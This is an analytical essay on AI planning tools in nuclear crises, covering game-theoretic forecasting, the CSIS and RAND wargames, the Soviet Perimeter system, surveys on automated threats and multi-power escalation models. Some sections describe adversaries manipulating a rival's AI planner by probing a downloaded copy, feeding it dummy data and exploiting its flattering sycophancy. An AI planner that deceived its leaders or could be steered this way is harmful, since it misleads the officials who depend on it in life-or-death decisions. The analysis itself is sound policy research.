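A rival can also defeat a forecast by acting unpredictably. Suppose North plans to land troops at either the island's harbour, which is worth 3, or its airfield, which is worth 1, and South can defend only one. If South's planner predicts the harbour, South defends it, and North should land at the airfield. If South's planner anticipates this and South defends the airfield, North should go back to the harbour. Each planner can keep reasoning about the other in this way, and any definite prediction fails once North anticipates it.

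In game theory, the regress ends when both sides choose at random with the right probabilities. South should defend the harbour three times in four. North then gains 0.75 on average wherever it lands, because the harbour is worth three times as much as the other site but is undefended only a third as often. North should land at the harbour only one time in four. If it landed there more often, South could gain by defending the harbour every time. Even a perfect planner on South's side could only forecast a 25 per cent chance of a landing at the harbour.

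Both planners could still agree that North's average gain would be 0.75. Random behaviour therefore makes predictions of individual moves less reliable, but has less effect on forecasts of the overall result, which the bargaining model depends on. Keay makes a related argument that, in nuclear crises, AI is more useful for mapping the many ways a war could develop than for predicting which one will happen.

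Unpredictability has mixed effects on nuclear risk. Choosing hiding places at random helps protect North's missile trucks. But if a government deliberately makes its response to an attack unpredictable, its rival may underestimate that response. Russia's 2024 statement of nuclear deterrence policy calls for keeping the adversary in "uncertainty regarding the scale, time and place of retaliatory action", according to Zatsepina. Even the most capable planner cannot infer a precise threshold from a doctrine that deliberately leaves it vague.

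### Planners with different ideas of deterrence

North's planner also needs some idea of why South acts as it does. English speakers translate the Russian word *sderzhivanie* as "deterrence", but it is closer to "holding back" or "restraining". Zatsepina draws on specialists who think the difference matters in practice. In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening to act, whereas *sderzhivanie* can include acting early to limit what an opponent does.

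Suppose South follows the Russian idea and jams some of North's satellites early in the dispute, to warn North off and avoid a war. North's developers built its planner on Western cases, in which a state that jams satellites is usually about to fight, so the planner treats the jamming as the start of an attack. South's planner might make the opposite mistake and, if it expects a determined opponent to act early, treat North's restraint as a sign that North will give up the island.

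This mismatch can arise without any AI planner. Zatsepina's example is a finding by Michael Kofman and Anya Fink that Western experts kept attributing to Russia a strategy of exploiting gaps in the range of American nuclear yields, although Russian military doctrine contains no such logic. Replacing South's planner with human staff would therefore not remove the problem. Zatsepina also claims that AI would amplify it, because the software is fast and opaque and officers may find its output authoritative.

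AI could also reduce the mismatch. A language model can read decades of Russian military writing in the original, which few American or British officers can do. Developers could have it assess each move under both ideas of deterrence and report where the answers differ. If a planner rated the jamming as alarming under Western assumptions but routine under Russian ones, North's president would at least see that the conclusion depended on the assumption.

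Russian strategists use the term "reflexive control" for shaping what an opponent perceives so that its own reasoning leads it to the decision you want. This requires a detailed understanding of how the opponent thinks, which may be easier to gain if the opponent follows an AI planner's advice, especially if you can obtain the same planner.

### When both planners share a model

The two sides' developers might build their planners from the same language model, or from different models trained on much the same histories and strategic texts. One Chinese team reported using DeepSeek to assess battlefield scenarios, and DeepSeek has released models that anyone can download. Planners that share a model will tend to make the same mistakes, which could make war more or less likely depending on the mistake.

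Suppose each side really has an even chance of winning, and war would again cost each 0.1:

| Shared mistake | North's estimate of its chance | South's estimate of its chance | Conflict | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners overrate North | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Both overrate whichever side attacks first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | No |
| Each flatters its own side | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 | No |

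If both planners overrate North, South concedes more than it needs to, but the peace holds because the two sides agree on the odds, even though both are wrong. If both overrate the attacker, each side sees a 0.7 chance of winning if it moves first and 0.3 if it waits. Fearon showed that a gap this large relative to the cost of war leaves no agreement that both sides would keep, because one of them would always gain by breaking it. The third mistake, the sycophancy that China's *PLA Daily* warned about, would make the two governments disagree even if they used exactly the same software.

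Shared models also make agreement less informative. Suppose North's planner forecasts that a blockade of the island would stay conventional, and it is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. North's spies then steal a matching forecast from South's planner. If the planners are equally accurate and err independently, the chance that they are right rises to 94 per cent. If they are the same model working from the same information, it stays at 80 per cent. North's president could easily mistake the stolen forecast for independent confirmation.

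A rival that knows which model a planner uses can also run its own copy. Before the crisis began, South could test thousands of troop movements on the copy to find one that makes the copy recommend a retreat. This would be reflexive control by trial and error. North can make copying harder by adding secret data and instructions, and its president may still reject the recommendation.

A copy could also reassure South if it showed that North's planner rarely recommended striking first. Rivals might even share some information about their planners for that reason. Experiments in which AI models play against copies of themselves give some idea of how identical planners might behave against each other, though most real rivals would probably have different systems.

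### Seeing the rival's fear

The bargaining model treats a rival mainly as something to forecast. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI could also help leaders understand a rival's fears, as they summarise in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs prepared by Erskine (2025). They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", an openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that the leaders' own actions helped cause that fear. AI could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss, and offer a detached view when people are angry or afraid. Holmes and Wheeler test the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer.

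A planner already does a simple version of this if it accounts for how a peaceful South would react to North's moves. Before North's president chooses a reply, the planner could also describe the crisis as South's president probably sees it.

Thought experiments about past crises probably make predicting an opponent look easier than it would be. Historians now know a good deal about Soviet fears in 1983, but NATO officers had to plan Able Archer without that knowledge, and an AI system would have depended on the same intelligence they had. Holmes and Wheeler accept that unknowns are difficult to include in a model. They also warn that relying too heavily on AI could make diplomacy impersonal, and say that AI cannot replace the trust leaders build by meeting face to face.

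Zatsepina objects that the proposed benefits of AI for stability, including this one, depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This objection is strong for joint projects, such as using AI to verify arms-control agreements. It is weaker here, because South doesn't have to cooperate, or even know, for North to ask its planner how South sees the crisis. The greater difficulty is judging whether the planner's answer is correct. If South is preparing to attack, a sympathetic account of its fears could lead North to delay its defence. A planner would serve its president better by presenting both interpretations, that South is frightened and that it is aggressive, with the evidence for each.

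### The CSIS experiment

Few researchers have tested how people behave when they face a rival that uses AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports an experiment from early 2023 on whether it matters how much decision-makers know about the rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all advised an invented country called Green, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange, against a rival called Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear second-strike capability.

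The organisers assigned the players at random to two groups and gave them the same briefing except for one piece of intelligence. One group knew how extensive Purple's AI capabilities were compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had such capabilities but not how it used them. Purple followed a script and escalated in every round whatever the players did, but the players did not know this.

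In the first round, a crisis short of war, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. In the second, Purple's missiles struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four Green military advisers. In the third, Purple launched conventional attacks on Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, the players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network to hit. They also rated the risk of nuclear escalation on a six-point scale.

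In the first round, the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were. Both tried to calm the crisis through diplomacy while gathering more intelligence. The group that knew about Purple's AI may have leaned toward milder responses. It chose the mildest kind 10 times, against 4 for the other group, partly because its members expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals. The group that did not know chose mid-range responses 23 times, against 14, to test how Purple would react, and wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty.

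Once the fighting began, the groups still gave similar ratings of the nuclear risk and did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's network they chose to attack. In the second round, some players who did not know how Purple used AI worried that destroying Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old data and giving worse advice. The only significant difference between the groups came in the third round, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional strikes but stayed below the nuclear threshold. They argued that a forceful response would prevent worse fighting later and make up for what they did not know. Players who knew more chose limited strikes and talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders.

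The CSIS experiment cannot show that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, as CSIS concludes. With about 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, so its non-significant results are weak evidence that there was no effect. The one significant result could also be a false positive. CSIS reports six comparisons, and if knowing about Purple's AI made no difference, six independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time.

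CSIS notes that the players' age, sex and type of experience may have influenced the results, and that future games should include more people from outside the United States. It also wants to test more levels of AI capability, including no AI. Without such a comparison, the experiment can show how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI but not how they respond to the AI itself.

The design also left out mutual prediction. Purple's script did not change with the players' choices, so they could neither calm it with reassurance nor provoke it with a harsh response. Players could worry about how Purple's algorithms would interpret a reconnaissance flight, but the game had no algorithm that could misinterpret the flight.

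## Threats and signals that pass through machines

Some players in the CSIS experiment wanted to signal to Purple's algorithms as well as to its leaders. A signal is an act or statement that a government uses to tell an adversary about its intentions or resolve. Signals have always had to make sense to foreign officials, but if those officials have an AI planner, signals also have to make sense to the software, whose interpretation may reach the president first. Nuclear deterrence depends on threats, which are a kind of signal. The state making a threat can have a machine carry it out, and the state receiving it can use a machine to judge how seriously to take it.

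### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose North threatens to answer any landing on the island with nuclear weapons, and South has a second-strike capability. If South lands anyway, North's president must choose between losing the island and starting a war that would destroy North. Giving up the island is better. South's president knows this and may decide that the threat is a bluff. Allies doubt promises to defend them for the same reason. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

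Some historical evidence supports the doubters. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states with anything beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought to drive them out.

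Nuclear threats are hardest to believe when they are made on behalf of an ally or over territory. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own cities is easier to believe, although retaliation cannot undo the attack. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, points to research on revenge suggesting that people hit back even when they gain nothing by it.

Schelling's answer was commitment, a step that binds a state to carry out a threat or promise by limiting its later choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen, and if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

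Schelling also described a weaker kind of threat that "leaves something to chance". Two climbers are roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can step closer to the edge and raise the risk that they both fall. A state can similarly increase the risk of a war that nobody chooses by raising its alert level or letting junior commanders decide to fire.

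The chance does not have to be large. Suppose South would gain 10 by taking the island and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If South puts the chance that North will carry out its threat at *p*, landing is worth

(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 1,000

which falls below zero once *p* passes 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The threshold is higher if South wants the island more. If South's leaders expected to lose power without it and valued it at 300, the threat would have to carry a 23 per cent chance of execution.

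Automating a threat is the extreme form of committing to it. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would launch by itself and reasoned, in a passage Johnson quotes, that the more automatic it was, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". A computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

### What the Soviet Dead Hand did

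The best-known real system of this kind is Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Once officials switched it on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether its communication links to the General Staff in Moscow still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut itself down, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

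If the communication links had failed, Perimeter passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who then had to decide whether to use it. If that person chose to launch, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could fire even if their own crews were dead.

Accounts agree that a person in the bunker made the last decision, but they differ on how many people were there. Beudot says there were three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. A 2012 article in West Hawaii Today about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, mentions a handful of officers who would decide whether to launch. Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, so it is wrong to compare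 it with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody could stop.

Perimeter also had a different purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 *Wired* interview in which Yarynich and another Soviet insider said the system was there to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who receives a warning of attack, and who knows that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed, can wait to see whether the warning is true. On this account Perimeter, like a missile submarine, made it less urgent to fire first.

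This would also explain why the Soviet government kept quiet about Perimeter. Some Western specialists had heard of the system earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still called the *Wired* article a "public unveiling", 24 years after Perimeter entered service. A secret machine can reassure the government that owns it, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Schwartz and Horowitz think Perimeter may still be active in some form. Some media reports say it now uses AI, but there is no official confirmation.

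### Whether America needs one

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States should consider "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could arrive with so little warning that a first strike might cripple American command systems before a president could order retaliation. A machine certain to retaliate would remove the attacker's hope of escaping punishment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the argument in the same outlet.

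Michael Depp and Paul Scharre replied, also in War on the Rocks, that a machine in Stanislav Petrov's place might have relayed the false alarm of 1983, because AI systems often lack his understanding of context. Other critics argue that too little data on nuclear war exists to train such a system, that an enemy might hack it, and that a system based on machine learning would be harder to inspect than Dead Hand, which follows fixed rules. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams favour using AI for many nuclear tasks but want a human to make every decision about using the weapons.

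The point about context has weakened as AI models have improved. A current model might well identify five missiles as an odd first strike, if only because its training data includes accounts of Petrov. But the next false alarm will probably be odd in a way nobody has written about, and the objection about missing data still applies.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether American retaliation is in danger. The problem Lowther and McGiffin describe is one of command, since submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack but lack an order to launch. A government can solve that problem without letting a machine launch weapons. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders for various circumstances, and even Perimeter left the decision to people. According to an episode of ChinaTalk, the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain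 of command but Russia does. This fits the expectation that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take more risks with AI.

### A survey of the public and members of parliament

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear attack, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use an automated threat to deter a military response to its invasion of another country. Their survey experiments use a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

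In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said how strongly they supported Britain joining a NATO attack that crossed the line.

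The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first public sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers dropped "rather than Putin" from the later versions because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public saw one kind of threat, but each member of parliament (MP) saw both, in random order, because the MP sample was small.

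| Sample | Was the automated threat more credible? | Were people readier to back down? | Did they see a higher risk of accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
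| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | Yes: support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

Only the first version found that automation made the threat both more credible and more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz's magazine article combines the results to say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which oversimplifies the MPs' results. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the average shift on the seven-point scale the MPs actually used was 0.18 of a point.

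The figures for accidents make the MPs' answers harder to explain. In *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use with Putin in control at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 per cent by accident if it did not, a difference of about 12 points. With the machine in control, the figures were 39.1 and 28.2 per cent, a difference of about 11 points. By these estimates, backing down reduced the risk no more with the machine in control than with Putin. The same was roughly true in the first public sample, where both risks were about 13 points higher with the machine in control.

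Something other than the odds of nuclear war must have influenced the MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an untried machine that nobody can bargain with, and preferred to be safe. They also suggest that MPs found it easier to justify retreating from an unprecedented threat. Johnson made a similar point a year before the survey. He argued that if the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, the crisis is less of a test of wills, and backing down does less damage to a leader's reputation. No one has directly tested either explanation yet.

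Explicit threats had a larger effect than automation. All respondents, including the MPs, first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Among MPs, an explicit threat with Putin in control moved opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 of a point, and automation added another 0.18, so a leader could get about two-thirds of the combined effect without automation.

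The survey also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, an advantage the automated threat would seldom have in reality. A real target would have to guess whether the system was on, knowing that most leaders hate giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system or announcing it publicly, and argue that even an uncertain claim may frighten people. They leave the size of that effect to later research.

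### When both rivals automate

Only one side in the survey had an automated system. If two rivals each had one, the chance of a mistaken launch would roughly double. Suppose each system has a 0.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake in any crisis. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995², or about 1 per cent, in a single crisis and 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, over ten. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real rate.

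Errors also weaken the threat. A threat works by making obedience safer than defiance, and a machine that might fire either way reduces that difference. If South expects North's machine to misfire 0.5 per cent of the time even when South does nothing, South loses 5 on average by staying at home (0.005 × 1,000). To deter a landing, the chance of war after a landing now has to exceed about 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

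Two rivals could still end up automating although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose North and South each hold an island that the other covets, and that in a crisis each has a 60 per cent chance of losing its island unless it has an automated threat, which prevents any attempt. Losing an island costs 10, and a nuclear war costs each side 1,000. North's average loss per crisis is then:

| | South keeps human control | South automates |
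|---|---|---|
| North keeps human control | 6 | 11 |
| North automates | 5 | 10 |

Whatever South does, North does slightly better by automating, and the same is true for South. Both therefore automate, and each loses 10 on average, compared with 6 if neither had. Both end up worse off because each machine endangers both countries but protects only its owner's island. If the chance of losing an island were 40 per cent instead of 60, human control would add only 4 to North's average loss, and neither side would want the machine.

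A human who can stop the launch makes a mistaken launch much less likely and still leaves enough of a threat to deter. Suppose an officer would cancel nine launches in ten, whether or not the launch was a mistake. The chance of execution after a landing is still 10 per cent, ten times what deterrence needs in the first example. The error rate for each machine falls to 0.05 per cent, and the joint risk over ten crises falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance requires only a small chance of execution, so the case for a machine that nobody can stop is weak even if deterrence is the only goal. This holds only if the officer has time to act and does not simply trust the machine.

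An AI planner can create a milder commitment without automated launch. If North's president has publicly promised to follow the planner's advice in a crisis, breaking the promise would be embarrassing. South would then have reason to care what the planner recommends, and less reason to expect a phone call to the president to change anything. The governments that have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have not ruled out such a promise.

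### How a planner interprets restraint and resolve

Military moves are ambiguous even when only people interpret them. In a Department of Defense (2014) simulation of a war with China, the Chinese side moved long-range nuclear missiles out of their garrisons and into hiding. The American players took this as a deliberate signal of resolve. But the move also protects the missiles from attack and could be the first step towards firing them, which is the same problem North's trucks pose.

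In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird warns that a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull in enemy operations as a chance to attack, when the enemy had slowed down to allow talks. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparation to strike. Laird was writing about autonomous weapons, but an AI planner could make either mistake in the options it recommends.

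Suppose South stops its bomber flights for two days to show restraint. North's planner starts with a 20 per cent estimate that South intends to attack. If a peaceful South would pause three times in ten and a South preparing an attack would pause one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. But North's developers trained the planner on exercises in which the attacker often rested its crews before a big raid. The planner therefore uses a figure of six times in ten for an attacking South, and South's show of restraint raises the estimate to 33 per cent.

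South can reduce this risk by choosing a signal that would put an attacker at a disadvantage. It might move its bombers to bases too far away to reach North quickly. If a peaceful South would do that one time in five and an attacker one time in fifty, the estimated probability that South is an attacker falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. Diplomats have always preferred signals that require a sacrifice, because anyone can send one that doesn't. When the signal is meant for an AI planner, South also has to know which sacrifices the software takes into account.

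The players in the CSIS experiment worried that Purple's warning systems could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation when Green sent extra reconnaissance flights. But they also thought a planner might overreact less than its critics fear. Because wars are rare and reconnaissance flights are common, they reasoned, software trained on past data would usually treat the flights as routine. This is a good argument about flights, but it is worrying when a warning is real, because a planner that classifies most alarming moves as routine may also misclassify the one its government most needs to notice.

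### RAND's wargame

RAND tried to explore such problems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame that predates today's large language models. The study's lead researcher, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The organisers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. The conflict was conventional, and the players did not have AI planners in the sense used here.

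The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. The organisers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. This was true only until the fighting killed people, after which, Wong recalled, "it was a different game".

This may explain another finding, that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. Putting a crew at risk helps commit a government to respond, because it will be under great pressure to do so if the ship is sunk. An attacker might expect to get away with sinking a drone. However, RAND also found that allies and adversaries may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker promise of protection. Both findings can hold, because a government can remain fully committed to an ally while making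 it less risky for an enemy to test that commitment.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. Giving a system more autonomy surrenders some control, much as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. This signal has the same weakness as Dead Hand, because an adversary can photograph a ship leaving port but can't see a software setting. The player has to announce the change, and could announce it without making it.

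RAND's most useful idea for thinking about AI planners is that they create more ways for two sides to misunderstand each other. Deterrence used to require people to understand other people. If both sides have machines, people also have to understand the other side's machines, and each side's machines have to interpret both the other side's people and its machines. North's president might understand South's president perfectly and still be surprised, because South's president was acting on a planner's advice. The study predicted that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

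That expectation may be out of date. Current language models can follow the hints in a diplomatic note far better than anything available in 2020. The finding about speed is also weaker than it looks, because the rules of a game determine how fast the machines escalate. CSIS criticises studies of this type for aiming at "gaining perspective" rather than testing hypotheses. RAND itself called the work exploratory, and one game cannot show how often escalation would happen. Wargames are good at turning up things their organisers had not planned for, such as the use of autonomy settings as signals in this one.

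### Misleading the other side's planner

A government can also deliberately mislead a rival's AI planner. Since the planner depends on the data its owners collect, the government can deceive it with dummy vehicles, false radio traffic or doctored images, or by corrupting the records it learns from. Besides hiding missiles from attack, as described in earlier sections, such deception can make the planner misjudge the government's strength or intentions and so give the rival's president bad advice.

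In wargames, some experienced people have been attracted to the idea of interfering with an opponent's computer systems. Some of the CSIS players who knew about Purple's AI wanted new ways to confuse the software that helped its leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to gain an advantage without provoking Purple as a missile strike would. In another set of wargames, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's NC3, and many groups used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it went on to launch a nuclear attack.

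Misleading a planner is dangerous for the deceiver because a single lie changes more than one of the planner's estimates. Suppose South parks 20 dummy bombers beside 20 real ones to deter North from landing on its island. North's planner raises its estimate of the losses North would suffer in a landing. It also raises its estimate of the chance that South is about to attack, from 25 to 40 per cent, because South appears to have doubled the bombers within reach of North. If the planner has also found a good counterforce plan, North is better off striking first once that chance passes 33 per cent, so the dummies that protect the island also put South's cities at risk.

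Pretending to be weak can fail in the opposite way. If South hides its real bombers so well that North's planner counts only five, North may conclude that the island is easy to take. South then has to fight a war that its bombers could have prevented if North had known about them.

Cutting off a planner's information carries a similar risk. CSIS warns that blinding an adversary could set off a system like Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter. According to published accounts, blinding alone would not trigger Perimeter, because it checked for lost communications only after its sensors had detected a nuclear explosion. Other systems may have less strict rules, and an attacker can't be sure what they are.

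Deception also reduces trust that the deceiver may need later. Suppose North learns that some of South's images were fake. When South next stops its bomber flights to show restraint, North's planner assigns a 50 per cent chance that the pause is staged, whether or not South plans to attack. The pause would otherwise have cut the planner's estimate of an attack from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, but now it cuts it only to about 17 per cent.

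If the dummy bombers bring North close to striking, South's quickest way to prevent an attack is to phone North's president and admit that half of the 40 bombers are plywood. The president might not believe this, because South would be admitting that it had just deceived North, and North's planner would still be showing images of 40 bombers.

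## Three or more nuclear powers

If South's president phones North to admit that half of South's 40 bombers are plywood, other nuclear powers that have seen the bombers by satellite may still think all 40 are real. Most deterrence theory considers only two sides, but nine states now have nuclear weapons.

### Nine arsenals and no treaty

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia has about 4,400 in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700 and China about 620. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit. The two countries also exchanged figures on their forces under the treaty, most recently in September 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a policy organisation, warns that losing this information encourages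 each side to plan for the worst case. Developers of an AI planner would have to estimate the missing figures.

Many accounts expect China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, and Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the figure in August 2026. It is an old extrapolation. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that extending China's 2019–2021 growth rate to 2035 produces that number. The Pentagon has left it out of its reports on China since the 2022 edition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon still projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 but says that production slowed in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and would have to add about 90 a year to reach 1,500 by 2035.

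### Adding a third state to the reaction model

Two rivals' alerts die out if each answers the other's rise with a smaller one, but adding a third nuclear power can make them grow. Suppose North raises its readiness by 10 units and every state has a reaction coefficient *r* of 0.6. If South is the only rival, it adds 6, North then adds 3.6, and the increases keep shrinking. If there is a third power, East, and all three distrust one another, South and East each add 6. North reacts to both and adds 7.2, while South and East react to each other and add 3.6 each. The three states' increases total 10, then 12, then 14.4, with each round 1.2 times the last.

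With *n* states, each unit of increase prompts *r* units from each of the *n* − 1 others, so alerts grow if

*r* × (*n* − 1) > 1

With *r* at 0.6, the left side of the stability condition is 0.6 for two states but 1.2 for three, which is above the limit of 1, even though no planner has changed. North's engineers could therefore test their system against a perfect copy of South's, find the pair stable, and still be wrong about a crisis that involves a third state. For stability, *r* must be below 0.5 with three states and below 0.125 with nine. Richardson likewise concluded that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if every pair of them is stable.

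The formula assumes that every state reacts equally to all the others, that alerts have no ceiling and that nobody has allies. If some states ignore each other, the growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table of coefficients, which gives the average multiplication per round over a long crisis. In these cases every reaction that exists is still 0.6:

| Who reacts to whom | Growth factor | Result |
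|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 0.60 | Alerts die out |
| North against two allies who ignore each other's alerts | 0.85 | Alerts die out |
| A chain: United States, China, India, Pakistan | 0.97 | Alerts die out slowly |
| The same chain with Russia next to the United States | 1.04 | Alerts grow |
| Three mutual rivals | 1.20 | Alerts grow |

In the chains, each state reacts only to its neighbours on the list. An alarm spreads far even in the four-state chain, where alerts eventually settle. If the United States first raises its alert level by 10, Pakistan's eventually rises by 44, although Pakistan doesn't react to the United States directly. When Russia joins at the opposite end from Pakistan, alerts grow without limit, even though no state has more than two rivals.

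China may break the chain of alerts by not reacting to India. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Chinese leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s according to who they think the main adversary is, which was once the Soviet Union. If China now focuses mainly on the United States and ignores Indian alerts, the factor for the five states falls from 1.04 to 0.85. However, Zhang's evidence concerns the size of the arsenal over decades, and Chinese officers might still react to India within hours. An AI planner that monitors every neighbour continuously makes such a reaction more likely, and could restore the link between India and China even if no leader has decided to treat India as a main adversary.

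Alliances usually help stability in models of this kind. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proved that if a race is stable, it stays stable when two countries stop reacting to each other. The proof does not cover cases where outsiders react more strongly to the allies than before. If North raises its coefficient from 0.6 to 0.9 because it now faces a bloc, the factor in the second row of the table rises from 0.85 to 1.04.

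Real forces eventually reach their highest state of readiness, so growth means that all three states end up on full alert, where an error is most dangerous. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) suggests interpreting endless growth as a conflict that passes some threshold and turns into open fighting. It also allows a third party to calm the other two, as peacekeepers might. In one of its examples, a rivalry that would otherwise have grown without limit rises and falls in a cycle.

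The same paper gives a reason not to treat any of these factors as forecasts. Beckmann and colleagues compared the two-party equations with news data on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, found that an important prediction failed, and concluded that the equations are of limited use for modelling escalation. This section uses them only to show that a planner's safety depends on how many rivals are watching one another.

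### Planning against two rivals at once

Over years, states react in the same ways through force planning. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, expects growth in China's arsenal to press Washington to load more warheads onto existing missiles and eventually to build more missiles and bombers, which would in turn put pressure on Moscow. The Atlantic Council estimates that loading existing missiles could add one to two thousand American warheads, and expects China and Russia to feel pressure to respond.

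The numbers are so large because two rivals might attack together. Suppose North needs 10 surviving warheads to deter anyone, and South and East could each destroy 70 per cent of the warheads they target. North needs 34 warheads against either rival alone. If both attack, only 9 per cent survive and North needs 112. Better surveillance software widens the gap. If it lets each rival destroy 80 per cent, North needs 50 warheads against one and 250 against both.

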